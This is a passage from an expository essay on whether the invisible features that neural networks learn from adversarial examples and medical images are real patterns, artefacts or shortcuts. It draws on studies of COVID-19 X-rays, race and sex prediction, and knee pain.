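Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule makes the task especially hard, because a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. To label a dog correctly, the network must have learned from the invisible changes that the researchers made to other images when the target was "dog".

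Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain the reasoning by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples exploit bugs, meaning quirks of the network that are unrelated to the labels of ordinary images. A new network trained on these quirks would learn nothing useful about those images. In the second, adversarial examples reverse features that do predict the labels, so a new network can learn those features from the altered images. The scores support the second possibility, at least for the usual methods of attack.

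Ilyas and colleagues also tested the same idea in reverse. They built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was much harder to fool, so vulnerability depends partly on the data.

They also trained networks of five different designs on images altered to fool one particular network, with labels changed by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. One would expect this if attacks transfer because networks rely on the same fragile features.

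However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. As with the held-out scans from hospital A, a good score doesn't show that the invisible patterns would help with photographs from elsewhere.

### What leaked into the altered images

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on this work by other researchers, many of whom had run their own experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images contained faint traces of visible features. If the labels are random, furriness is at first unrelated to them, but an attack that makes images labelled "cat" very slightly furrier creates a relation that a network can learn.

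Goh tested this with a simple model that could use only ten features, all provably resistant to small changes. After training on the CIFAR-10 images with random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with the network's 63.3%. (Goh compares it with 88%, but that is the ImageNet score.) A more complex model might have scored higher, so 23.5% is a minimum. With the fixed rule, the simple model scored only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The network's 43.7% with the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for invisible features than its higher score with random targets.

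Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the information came from the first network, which had trained on correct labels. To show that no invisible changes were necessary, Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label the 50,000 training images. Wallace then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. In another test, a digit-reading network labelled pictures of clothes as digits, such as a dress as an 8. A network trained on those pictures and labels then read handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

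Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is the same phenomenon, because the leaked information is a useful feature. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse as a frog because the background is green, and a new network can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true. They also pointed out that their own result held for networks of different designs, so the new network could not simply have been copying the first one's weights.

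The reply makes a convincing case that the invisible changes contain predictive information, because under the fixed rule the visible content points to the wrong class. But Wallace's point still affects how we should interpret that information, because the changes record what a particular network had learned, in whatever form that network uses it. Nobody found the patterns by studying untouched photographs.

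### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also be bugs. He altered images to make one network give the target label while ten others, trained for the same task, kept giving the correct one. These attacks fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time, but made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a standard attack of the same size.

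Bugs can also arise where no informative feature is fragile. Nakkiran made images that were either all black or all white, with a little random noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. Anyone could sort them by overall brightness. He trained a network on 10,000 of them. After one pass through these images, before it had begun to memorise the wrong labels, the network was robust. Once it had trained long enough to match 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny change to almost any test image reversed its answer.

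Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so removing the bugs would not make networks safe from attack. They also note that a new network learned nothing from the attacks that failed to transfer, which supports their account of why others do transfer. Two altered photographs of a panda can therefore look identical to people and produce the same wrong answer for different reasons. Testing them on other networks gives some evidence about which reason applies.

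Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows how this can happen. For a feature that is a weighted sum of the input's numbers,

robust usefulness = usefulness − (size of the attack × sensitivity),

where sensitivity measures how far a change of a given size can move the feature, compared with how much it normally varies. In the artificial task, the average of the faint features has a sensitivity of about 31.6. An attack of size 0.06 therefore subtracts 1.90 from a usefulness of 0.95. Goh calls such a feature an ensemble, because it combines many features that are fragile and almost useless individually.

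Goh's other kind, a containment, combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose the amount of blue in a photograph helps to identify aeroplanes, and some pixel pattern hardly varies in real photographs and is unrelated to their labels. A feature that adds the two, with enough weight on the pattern, predicts aeroplanes about as well as blue does, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by altering the pattern. The combined feature meets the definition of a non-robust feature even though its fragile part is uninformative.

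Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows containments, but argue that containments can't explain the 43.7%. An attack on a containment changes only the useless part. A network trained on the resulting images would connect the informative part, the blue, with the wrong label, and so do badly on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the definition does, and Goh agrees that nobody has a definition that separates the two kinds.

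The fragile features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. In its experiments, a classifier trained on images where only non-robust features were useful still scored well above chance on images where only robust features were useful. If that is generally right, some of the invisible information may be a faint form of patterns that people can see.

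### Features that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever method it learns by. Ilyas and colleagues used only supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues added three methods that need no labels, in which the network learns to match two differently edited copies of the same image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise.

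They built two sets of CIFAR-10 images, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones, both extracted from supervised networks. They trained networks on each set using four learning methods, then fitted a simple model to each network's internal outputs to predict the labels. They divided this model's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

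Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will respond to it. The comparison goes too far, because the features in the relabelling experiment helped to classify untouched photographs, which a planted pattern would not do. Training without labels may also fail to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. The low ratio could therefore mean that the other methods miss a real regularity.

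The same paper also casts doubt on the robust features. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images did poorly against a stronger attack, and those trained with one of the label-free methods classified only 0.23% of attacked images correctly. Choosing the right training images is evidently not enough to make a network robust, so how networks learn and store features must matter too.

### Features that share neurons

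Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features, building on a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022). A layer with 20 neurons could store 20 features, one per neuron. If only a few features occur at a time, it can instead store 100 by giving each a different combination of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. The combinations overlap, so the presence of one feature slightly activates others.

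These side effects are small on ordinary images, and the network learns to ignore them, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.1. If the attacker activates each one by 0.2, their combined effect on "gibbon" is 50 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1, as if the feature were fully present, even if the photograph contains no evidence of a gibbon.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Since changing either superposition or vulnerability to attack affected the other, this is good evidence of a causal connection in these small networks.

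The evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker because nobody knows how to control its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity using a small number of features. It worked better on the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features, an average of 351 instead of 126 in the last stage of the network. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

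Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain the relabelling experiment, even though it sounds like a bug. They suggest that the invisible changes are overlapping pieces of features that are useful on ordinary images, and that a new network can learn from those pieces. They did not test this interpretation in their experiments. Two networks' features would also have to overlap in similar ways for the same attack to fool both.

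In a follow-up from August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi tries to combine this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave small networks 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, regardless of how often they occurred. With fewer features left to store, the networks needed less superposition.

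The exact match is less impressive than it sounds. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the networks were trained to minimise squared error, so losing a weak feature added about a 900th as much error as losing a strong one. The weak features also had no labels to predict, so they were fragile without being useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues intended. Elimadi describes the set-up as an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks.

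### Neither signal nor noise

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that fragile features might be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that an instrument or method produces by interacting with the world. Much of the debate assumed that these features are either real patterns in the data or noise, but an artefact is neither random noise nor a property of the thing under study.

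One of the examples that Buckner gives is the Doppler effect. Suppose a train's horn sounds a steady 400 hertz as the train passes a platform at 30 metres a second. With sound travelling at 340 metres a second, people on the platform hear about 439 hertz as it approaches and 368 as it leaves. Someone who didn't know about the effect would conclude that the horn had changed its note. Someone who did could use the same two numbers to calculate the train's speed:

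340 × (439 − 368) / (439 + 368) ≈ 30 metres a second.

The Gibbs phenomenon is an example from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. Where the signal jumps to a new level, the sum overshoots that level by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves eliminates it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

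Artefacts can therefore predict very well and still mislead. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else in Germany, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

Neural networks produce artefacts of their own. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the way the networks enlarged images and found ways to reduce them. Buckner suggests that image classifiers may create useful patterns in a similar way. Superposition is one possible mechanism.

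But a pattern that people can't see need not be an artefact. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, whereas most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for a bird choosing a mate. Those contrasts depend on a real property of the feathers, the way they reflect light.

### Grue and natural categories

We can't decide which patterns to rely on from predictive success alone. Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green before the start of 2100 or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but only the second implies that emeralds will still be green in 2101. Kripke's quaddition example raises a similar problem about which rule someone is following.

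Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but green could seem artificial for the same reason to someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2100 or green after). They would define green as grue before 2100 and bleen after. Goodman concluded that people prefer green only because they have long used it in successful predictions.

W. V. Quine thought that evolution could explain why we prefer categories that seem natural to us. Our ancestors survived partly because they noticed similarities that continued to hold, so we have some reason to trust those categories. This argument doesn't support trusting non-robust features, since attackers look for changes that people don't notice. But Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity and keep whichever categories work best. Buckner infers that science might make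 progress with features that people find unnatural, particularly in fields such as protein folding, for which evolution would not have prepared us.

Buckner compares Goh's containments to grue, because each makes a good feature worse by adding something arbitrary to it, and anyone could use the good feature alone instead. Buckner thinks ensembles might deserve a place in science, but describes them as robust, whereas Goh constructed them to be non-robust. The average in the artificial task is an ensemble, and a shift of 0.06 reverses it. Scientists might still want to use it where nobody is tampering with the measurements, since it is right 99.87% of the time, but a hospital that expected fraud would have reason to prefer the clear feature.

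Researchers can already test a fragile feature under new conditions, for instance by changing the camera, but they cannot test grue this way because nobody can examine an emerald from 2101 today.

### Sorting the features

Buckner proposes three steps for sorting the features that networks learn. Researchers would first discard features that don't predict anything on held-out data. They would then separate the features that people can understand from those they can't. Within the second group, they would try to distinguish artefacts from real patterns that only a machine detects, and treat the artefacts with suspicion until someone had explained their origin.

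The middle step is weak because Buckner treats "robust" and "understandable to people" as the same thing. Robustness is easier to measure than understanding, but it is not a substitute for it. The average in the artificial task is fragile, yet anyone can understand it from a short description. People can sometimes make sense of adversarial images too. Buckner cites an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which labels a computer would give. People chose the computer's label far more often than chance would predict.

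For the last step, Buckner recommends triangulation, a method that sociologists use when they can't fully trust any single kind of survey. They ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Researchers could similarly train many kinds of network on the same data and see which features the networks share.

Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods works as a test of this kind. The fragile features pass when researchers vary the design of the network but fail when they vary the training method. Buckner had anticipated that researchers who don't know which choices produce which features won't know what to vary. A hundred people on the platform will all hear the horn's note fall, but a passenger on the train will not, and adding more people on the platform would not show that the horn itself had changed its note.

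Disagreement between methods can mislead too, because the only method that detects a pattern may be right. A hundred people could miss a contrast in a patch of plumage that a bird would see. Triangulation works best when researchers already have some idea how each instrument could produce the pattern, and they are only beginning to understand this for neural networks.

Buckner's preprint suggests intervention as a further test. Medicine that stops a migraine aura doesn't change the forest. By contrast, if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, the pattern would be more than an artefact. The test is harder to apply to photographs. Editing a picture of a cat doesn't affect the cat, whether the edit alters a fragile pattern or paints over the ears, so researchers would have to intervene on the animal or on how they photograph it.

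### Whether an artefact depends on a purpose

Buckner doubts that anyone can define "artefact" without mentioning a purpose. Suppose doctors approximate the heart's electrical signal with smooth waves. The approximation will overshoot near sudden changes, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. This may help doctors measure the heart's rhythm because it marks those changes, but it could lead to a serious error if they need the voltage to set a pacemaker. Similarly, lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in a *Star Trek* film.

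The overshoot is an artefact in both cases, although it is helpful in one and dangerous in the other. The heart's voltage never reached that height, whatever the doctors were trying to measure, and a different method of approximation would not have produced the overshoot. We don't need to define an artefact here as an unwanted pattern, which would make it depend on what people want, although their purpose does determine whether an artefact is harmful.

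An artefact is a pattern that an instrument produces by interacting with the world and that is not a property of the thing under study. Without the second condition, the definition would include the shadow of a rib on an X-ray. That condition also makes the definition depend on purpose again, because people choose what to study. A lens flare that Abrams deliberately put in a film is an artefact if we are studying the scene in front of the camera, but a property of the film if we are studying the film itself.

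Once people have chosen what to study, whether a pattern is an artefact is a question of fact. They can ask whether the pattern would remain if the instrument changed and the thing being studied stayed the same. If it disappears, they still have to find out whether the first instrument created the pattern or only detected it. For example, the contrast in a bird's plumage disappears when a person looks at it, but a device that measures reflected light can show that the feathers haven't changed.

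Ilyas and colleagues describe the features they found as part of the geometry of the data. Their experiment supports this for the collection of photographs, but it doesn't show that the features belong to the animals. Many of the cat pictures might have come from a website that compresses its files in a particular way, and traces of that compression would then predict the label "cat" throughout the collection. Those traces would be a property of the collection, but an artefact for someone studying cats. Traces of a particular scanner raise the same problem in X-rays. To test whether a pattern comes from the cats or the photography, someone could photograph the same cats with other cameras and save the files in other formats. If the pattern disappeared, it probably came from the photography, and if it remained, it might be a regularity about cats that nobody has described.

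## Medical predictions whose basis doctors cannot see

Researchers have trained neural networks to predict things from medical images that specialists cannot see in them, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Even when a network predicts well, its accuracy doesn't show where the pattern comes from. The network may have detected a property of the body, an artefact of the equipment or a shortcut in the data. These can overlap, since a shortcut may depend on an artefact or a real property of the body.

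### Detecting COVID-19 at new hospitals

In 2020 many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network of the same kind on similar data to find out what it learned.

Their first collection drew on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the disease. The network did well on held-out X-rays from this collection but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Researchers call a test like the Spanish one, which uses data from a source not used in training, external validation.

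A model can do worse in external validation without having relied on a shortcut. The Spanish X-rays might have been harder to read than those in journals, which tend to print striking cases. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap. A second network, trained on the Spanish images, also did well on held-out images and badly on the other collection, even though its positive and negative cases came from the same region.

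Heat maps suggested that the network might be using a shortcut: the letters technicians place in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the letters between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without the disease, and divided them by about 280 for the patient who had it. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much for the patient with COVID-19, and only about four raised them more for the patient without it. The swap showed that the letters affected the network's predictions for these X-rays, which a heat map can only suggest.

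The network also responded to how patients stood. Shoulders appeared higher in the COVID-19 images, and moving one patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the network's predicted odds of disease by about 700. Some of its performance may still have come from the lungs. When the researchers trained another program to make X-rays resemble the opposite class, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the letters and the borders.

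Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 patients from the rest, a diagnostic model could use the same property. Such separation was possible in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A collection without these two shortcuts can still contain others, such as the letters.

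*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use.

### Beer, beans and shortcuts that travel

A shortcut can also keep working in external validation. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex at new hospitals about as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a network can predict the disease better than chance at both by detecting sex.

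In 2024, Brandon Hill and two colleagues published an experiment that took this problem to an absurd extreme. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people with worn knee joints or a high risk of them. The networks had to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports that they were 73% accurate for beer and 63% accurate for beans, and that the results were statistically significant. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients abstained. If 63% of them avoided beans, a program could score 63% by giving everyone that answer.

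A network could predict from patients' knees who eats beans or drinks beer, even if neither leaves a mark there. In a hypothetical group of patients, half are men, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women drink beer. A network that detects only sex, and predicts that every man drinks and every woman abstains, would be correct for 70% of the patients, while predicting that everyone drinks would be correct for 60%. The network would have detected a real property of the body, and its accuracy would carry over to any hospital whose patients had similar habits, but it would have learned nothing about how beer affects the knee.

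The network probably used other clues besides sex and race. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Equipment and diets change over time and differ between cities, so a network that recognised where or when an X-ray was taken could use that to guess what the person ate. Researchers could test this by comparing drinkers with abstainers of the same age and sex whose X-rays came from the same clinic in the same year. If the network then did no better than guessing, differences in age, sex, clinic or year would explain its success.

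We can dismiss the bean prediction without such a test only because we know a lot about beans and knees. If the label had been early diabetes, we might have mistaken a similar score for a discovery. The networks also produced heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes as spurious, and these might have made the result more convincing.

### Recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Radiologists generally believe that people can't do this by eye. The X-rays came from three collections covering about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, each network's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the collection it was trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from the other two. The networks therefore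 passed the test on X-rays from other collections, which the COVID-19 network had failed.

The researchers then tested possible explanations, in some cases by trying to predict race from the suspected cause alone. A low AUC in those tests counts against the explanation. To test bone density, they removed that information from the images, so a high AUC counts against it as the explanation.

| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC |
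|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Average brightness of tissues | Predict race from the averages alone | 0.50 |
| Bone density | Remove detail from the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

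Networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital location or one type of equipment also did well, which makes a simple difference between scanners a less likely explanation. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The main exception was a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which had an AUC of 0.75. Disease might matter more than the other tests suggest, though balancing a dataset usually also means training on fewer images.

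These tests are good evidence against any single explanation, but much weaker evidence against a combination. If a prediction depends on many faint cues, removing one makes little difference. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, removing 100 of the 10,000 faint features would lower the accuracy of predictions based on their average by less than 0.01 percentage points. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of factors, including those they tested, might be partly responsible.

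They also noted that in two of the collections all patients had gone through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". That presumption now looks doubtful, because in 2024 William Lotter reported that the settings for taking and processing X-rays account for part of the networks' ability to identify race. That part is an artefact. The settings are a clue to race only because hospitals use some of them more often for some groups than for others.

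Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This discards the anatomy, yet race was still partly predictable. An average discards much more than a full count, which may be why average brightness had failed. But the count depends on the patient's body as well as on the exposure and processing of the image, so either could explain the result.

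*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ on average between the groups in the data. Networks may do the same with chest X-rays, but the ultrasound results can't show whether they do, because ultrasound shows a different part of the body and involves different equipment.

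A better test would assign the imaging settings to each patient at random. The settings could not then predict race, so any remaining accuracy would have to come from differences between the patients. Those differences need not be inherited, since work, diet and medical care could also leave traces in the body. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

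It matters which features of a medical image reveal a patient's race, because diagnostic networks have missed disease more often in Black patients than in White ones. Gichoya and colleagues worry that such networks use race as a shortcut, although their experiments did not test this. Hospitals could standardise imaging settings if these carry much of the information about race, but there may be no practical way to remove it if it comes from hundreds of small differences in the body.

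### Sex from photographs of the retina

Retinal photographs are a clearer case. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from them, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups, but both came from the same sources as the training data, so this was a held-out test rather than external validation.

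Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to look at 100 heat maps without telling them what the network was predicting. The doctors found that 78% of the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted blood vessels. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks than those that scored 0.97. They also don't show whether the shape, colour or texture of the disc mattered.

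*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an external test in which the model identified sex correctly for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the central spot responsible for sharp vision, but for only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. The model therefore works on new patients, and the drop suggests that some of the information it uses is in or near the fovea. The drop is only weak evidence of this, because disease can also affect the rest of the retina and the quality of the photograph.

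Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps to generate guesses and then tested those guesses separately. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs, listed every feature it seemed to use, and measured those features in 100 new photographs. They then tested the promising features on another 400, which they had kept apart because testing so many features on one set of images would have produced some false discoveries by chance.

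Five differences held up, all of them small. In men, for instance, the area around the optic disc was darker and the network of blood vessels had more branches. The largest difference, in the number of points where vessels meet, was about 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve in each sex, a difference of that size gives an AUC of about 0.58. The five together would reach only about 0.65 even if they were independent, which they surely aren't.

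In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) did better with 42 other measurements, including colours and the angles of the main vessels, in 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. A weighted sum of these measurements scored 80.4% at predicting sex, compared with the 97% they quote for Poplin's networks. (Both figures appear to be AUCs written as percentages.) They still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. The networks may not use the 42 measurements, which people chose from what they already knew about eyes.

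The best evidence for a bodily cause comes from children. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* followed elementary school pupils. Measurements of this kind barely distinguished boys from girls at an average age of 8.5, with a score of 56.3%, but the score rose to 73.1% by 11.5. There is no obvious reason for a camera artefact to grow stronger as children approach puberty. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that sex hormones may be responsible for the change.

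People can learn some of the cues too. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that both ophthalmologists and non-experts became better at telling male retinas from female ones. Most of what the networks detect is therefore probably a property of the eye, though nobody has yet explained all of it. This intellectual debt matters little in practice, because doctors have easier ways to find out a patient's sex.

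### Knee pain that radiologists could not explain

The Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose X-rays researchers used to predict who avoided beans, also supplied the data for a more useful prediction. Many people have severe knee pain even though their X-rays look almost normal. Radiologists grade the damage from 0 to 4 on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the study scored on average 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point pain scale, and differences in the X-ray grade accounted for only 9% of that gap. The rest might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses.

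In 2021 American researchers investigated this by training a network mainly to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the grade that radiologists gave. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain. Across all patients, they explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

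The researchers checked in two ways whether the network was detecting a patient's race and predicting more pain for Black patients. The network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and, separately, among everyone else. After they adjusted for race, income and education, the link between the prediction and the pain weakened only slightly. Adjusting for 19 measures that radiologists already use did not weaken the link at all, so the network was not just giving new weights to known signs of damage.

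They also tested the network on each of the study's five sites after training it on the other four. It explained an average of 13% of the variation, still more than the grade's 10%. An unrelated hospital would be a harder test, since all five sites belonged to one study. Among patients who began with the same level of pain, those with a prediction one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

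Together, these checks are good evidence that the network found something in the knee that the standard grade misses. The radiologists may have applied their scale correctly; if so, the mistake was treating it as a complete measure of what makes a knee hurt. The researchers could not say which features the network relied on.

The finding could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. But a score that predicts pain doesn't necessarily predict who will benefit from an operation. To find out, researchers could recruit patients with severe pain, a bad score and a low grade, and offer surgery to a random half of them.

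### When the error is the useful part

In the knee study, the network disagreed with an expert standard that turned out to be incomplete. A disagreement with an established fact can also be informative. The 2026 paper *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* describes a model trained to predict the ages of 71,343 people in UK Biobank from photographs of their retinas. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.85 years. Nobody doubts the recorded ages, so measured against them, these differences are errors.

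Yet the difference between the predicted and the real age was associated with dementia, heart disease and death, even after allowing for real age and other known risks. This difference may be more useful than a correct prediction for studying how people age, although anyone who wants to know a patient's age should ignore it.

An error in one person's predicted age may still have nothing to do with disease. A blurred photograph could make a healthy retina look old, and so could a clouded lens, which is common in later life. To find out how much of the signal comes from the retina, researchers could exclude poor photographs and people with clouded lenses, then check whether the difference between predicted and actual age still predicts disease in other countries and with other cameras.

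### What each test can separate

External validation is good at exposing shortcuts that depend on one hospital's habits. It can miss shortcuts that exist everywhere, such as one based on a difference between the sexes, and it can make a real regularity look false if the new patients have a different form of the disease.

Removing a cue gives more direct evidence, but someone has to suspect the cue first. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on irrelevant areas of chest X-rays. The scores showed no sign of a shortcut in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. But the paper warns that a network can look at the right region and still use the wrong feature within it, which covering regions would not expose. *RoentMod*, from 2026, instead alters the content of chest X-rays to see which changes affect a model's answer. Such tests have become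 more important because many medical models now start from the same large pretrained networks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in one of these networks can spread to many tasks.

Comparing predictions with patients' outcomes can show that the experts' standard was wrong. But outcomes also depend on the care patients received, as they did for the asthma patients protected by intensive care. If doctors plan to change treatment because of a prediction, a randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether patients benefit.

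| Prediction | Result on data from the same source | What the network probably used | Test that settled the matter, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from chest X-rays | High accuracy | Mostly shortcuts | New hospitals, then swapping the letters |
| Beer and beans from knee X-rays | 73% and 63% correct | Shortcuts | Comparing similar patients from the same clinic and year |
| Race from chest X-rays | AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 | Partly artefacts, the rest unknown | Choosing the imaging settings at random |
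| Sex from retinal photographs | AUC of 0.97 | Mostly properties of the eye | New patients, and following children as they grow |
| Pain from knee X-rays | 16% of the variation explained | Probably a property of the knee | Comparison with reported pain, and a randomised trial before changing treatment |

Readers could not reliably infer the third column from the results in the second. The networks that predicted race and sex had similar scores, but imaging settings explain part of one result and probably little of the other. The knee network explained only a sixth of the variation in pain, yet it may be the most useful to patients. As in the example of the invented hospital A, a network can score well on held-out data from the same source whether it relies on features of the body, artefacts or shortcuts.

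MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Haoran Zhang of MIT, after studying bias in such models, advised hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. This avoids the drop in accuracy that can occur when a model moves to a new hospital. But the hospital would then be testing the model on its own patients, and a good result could still depend on a letter in the corner of the X-ray. If it did, the model's accuracy could fall when technicians started using a different letter.

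## Checking an answer without understanding it

A hospital may need years and a randomised trial to find out whether a prediction helps patients. Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer much faster, because a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof. In November 2026 they used this method to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, in about a day, even though the proof is too long for anyone to read. For other kinds of answer, people may have only the result of a game, an automatic score or somebody else's answer to check against, and sometimes they have nothing.

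### How a proof checker works

The mathematicians used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

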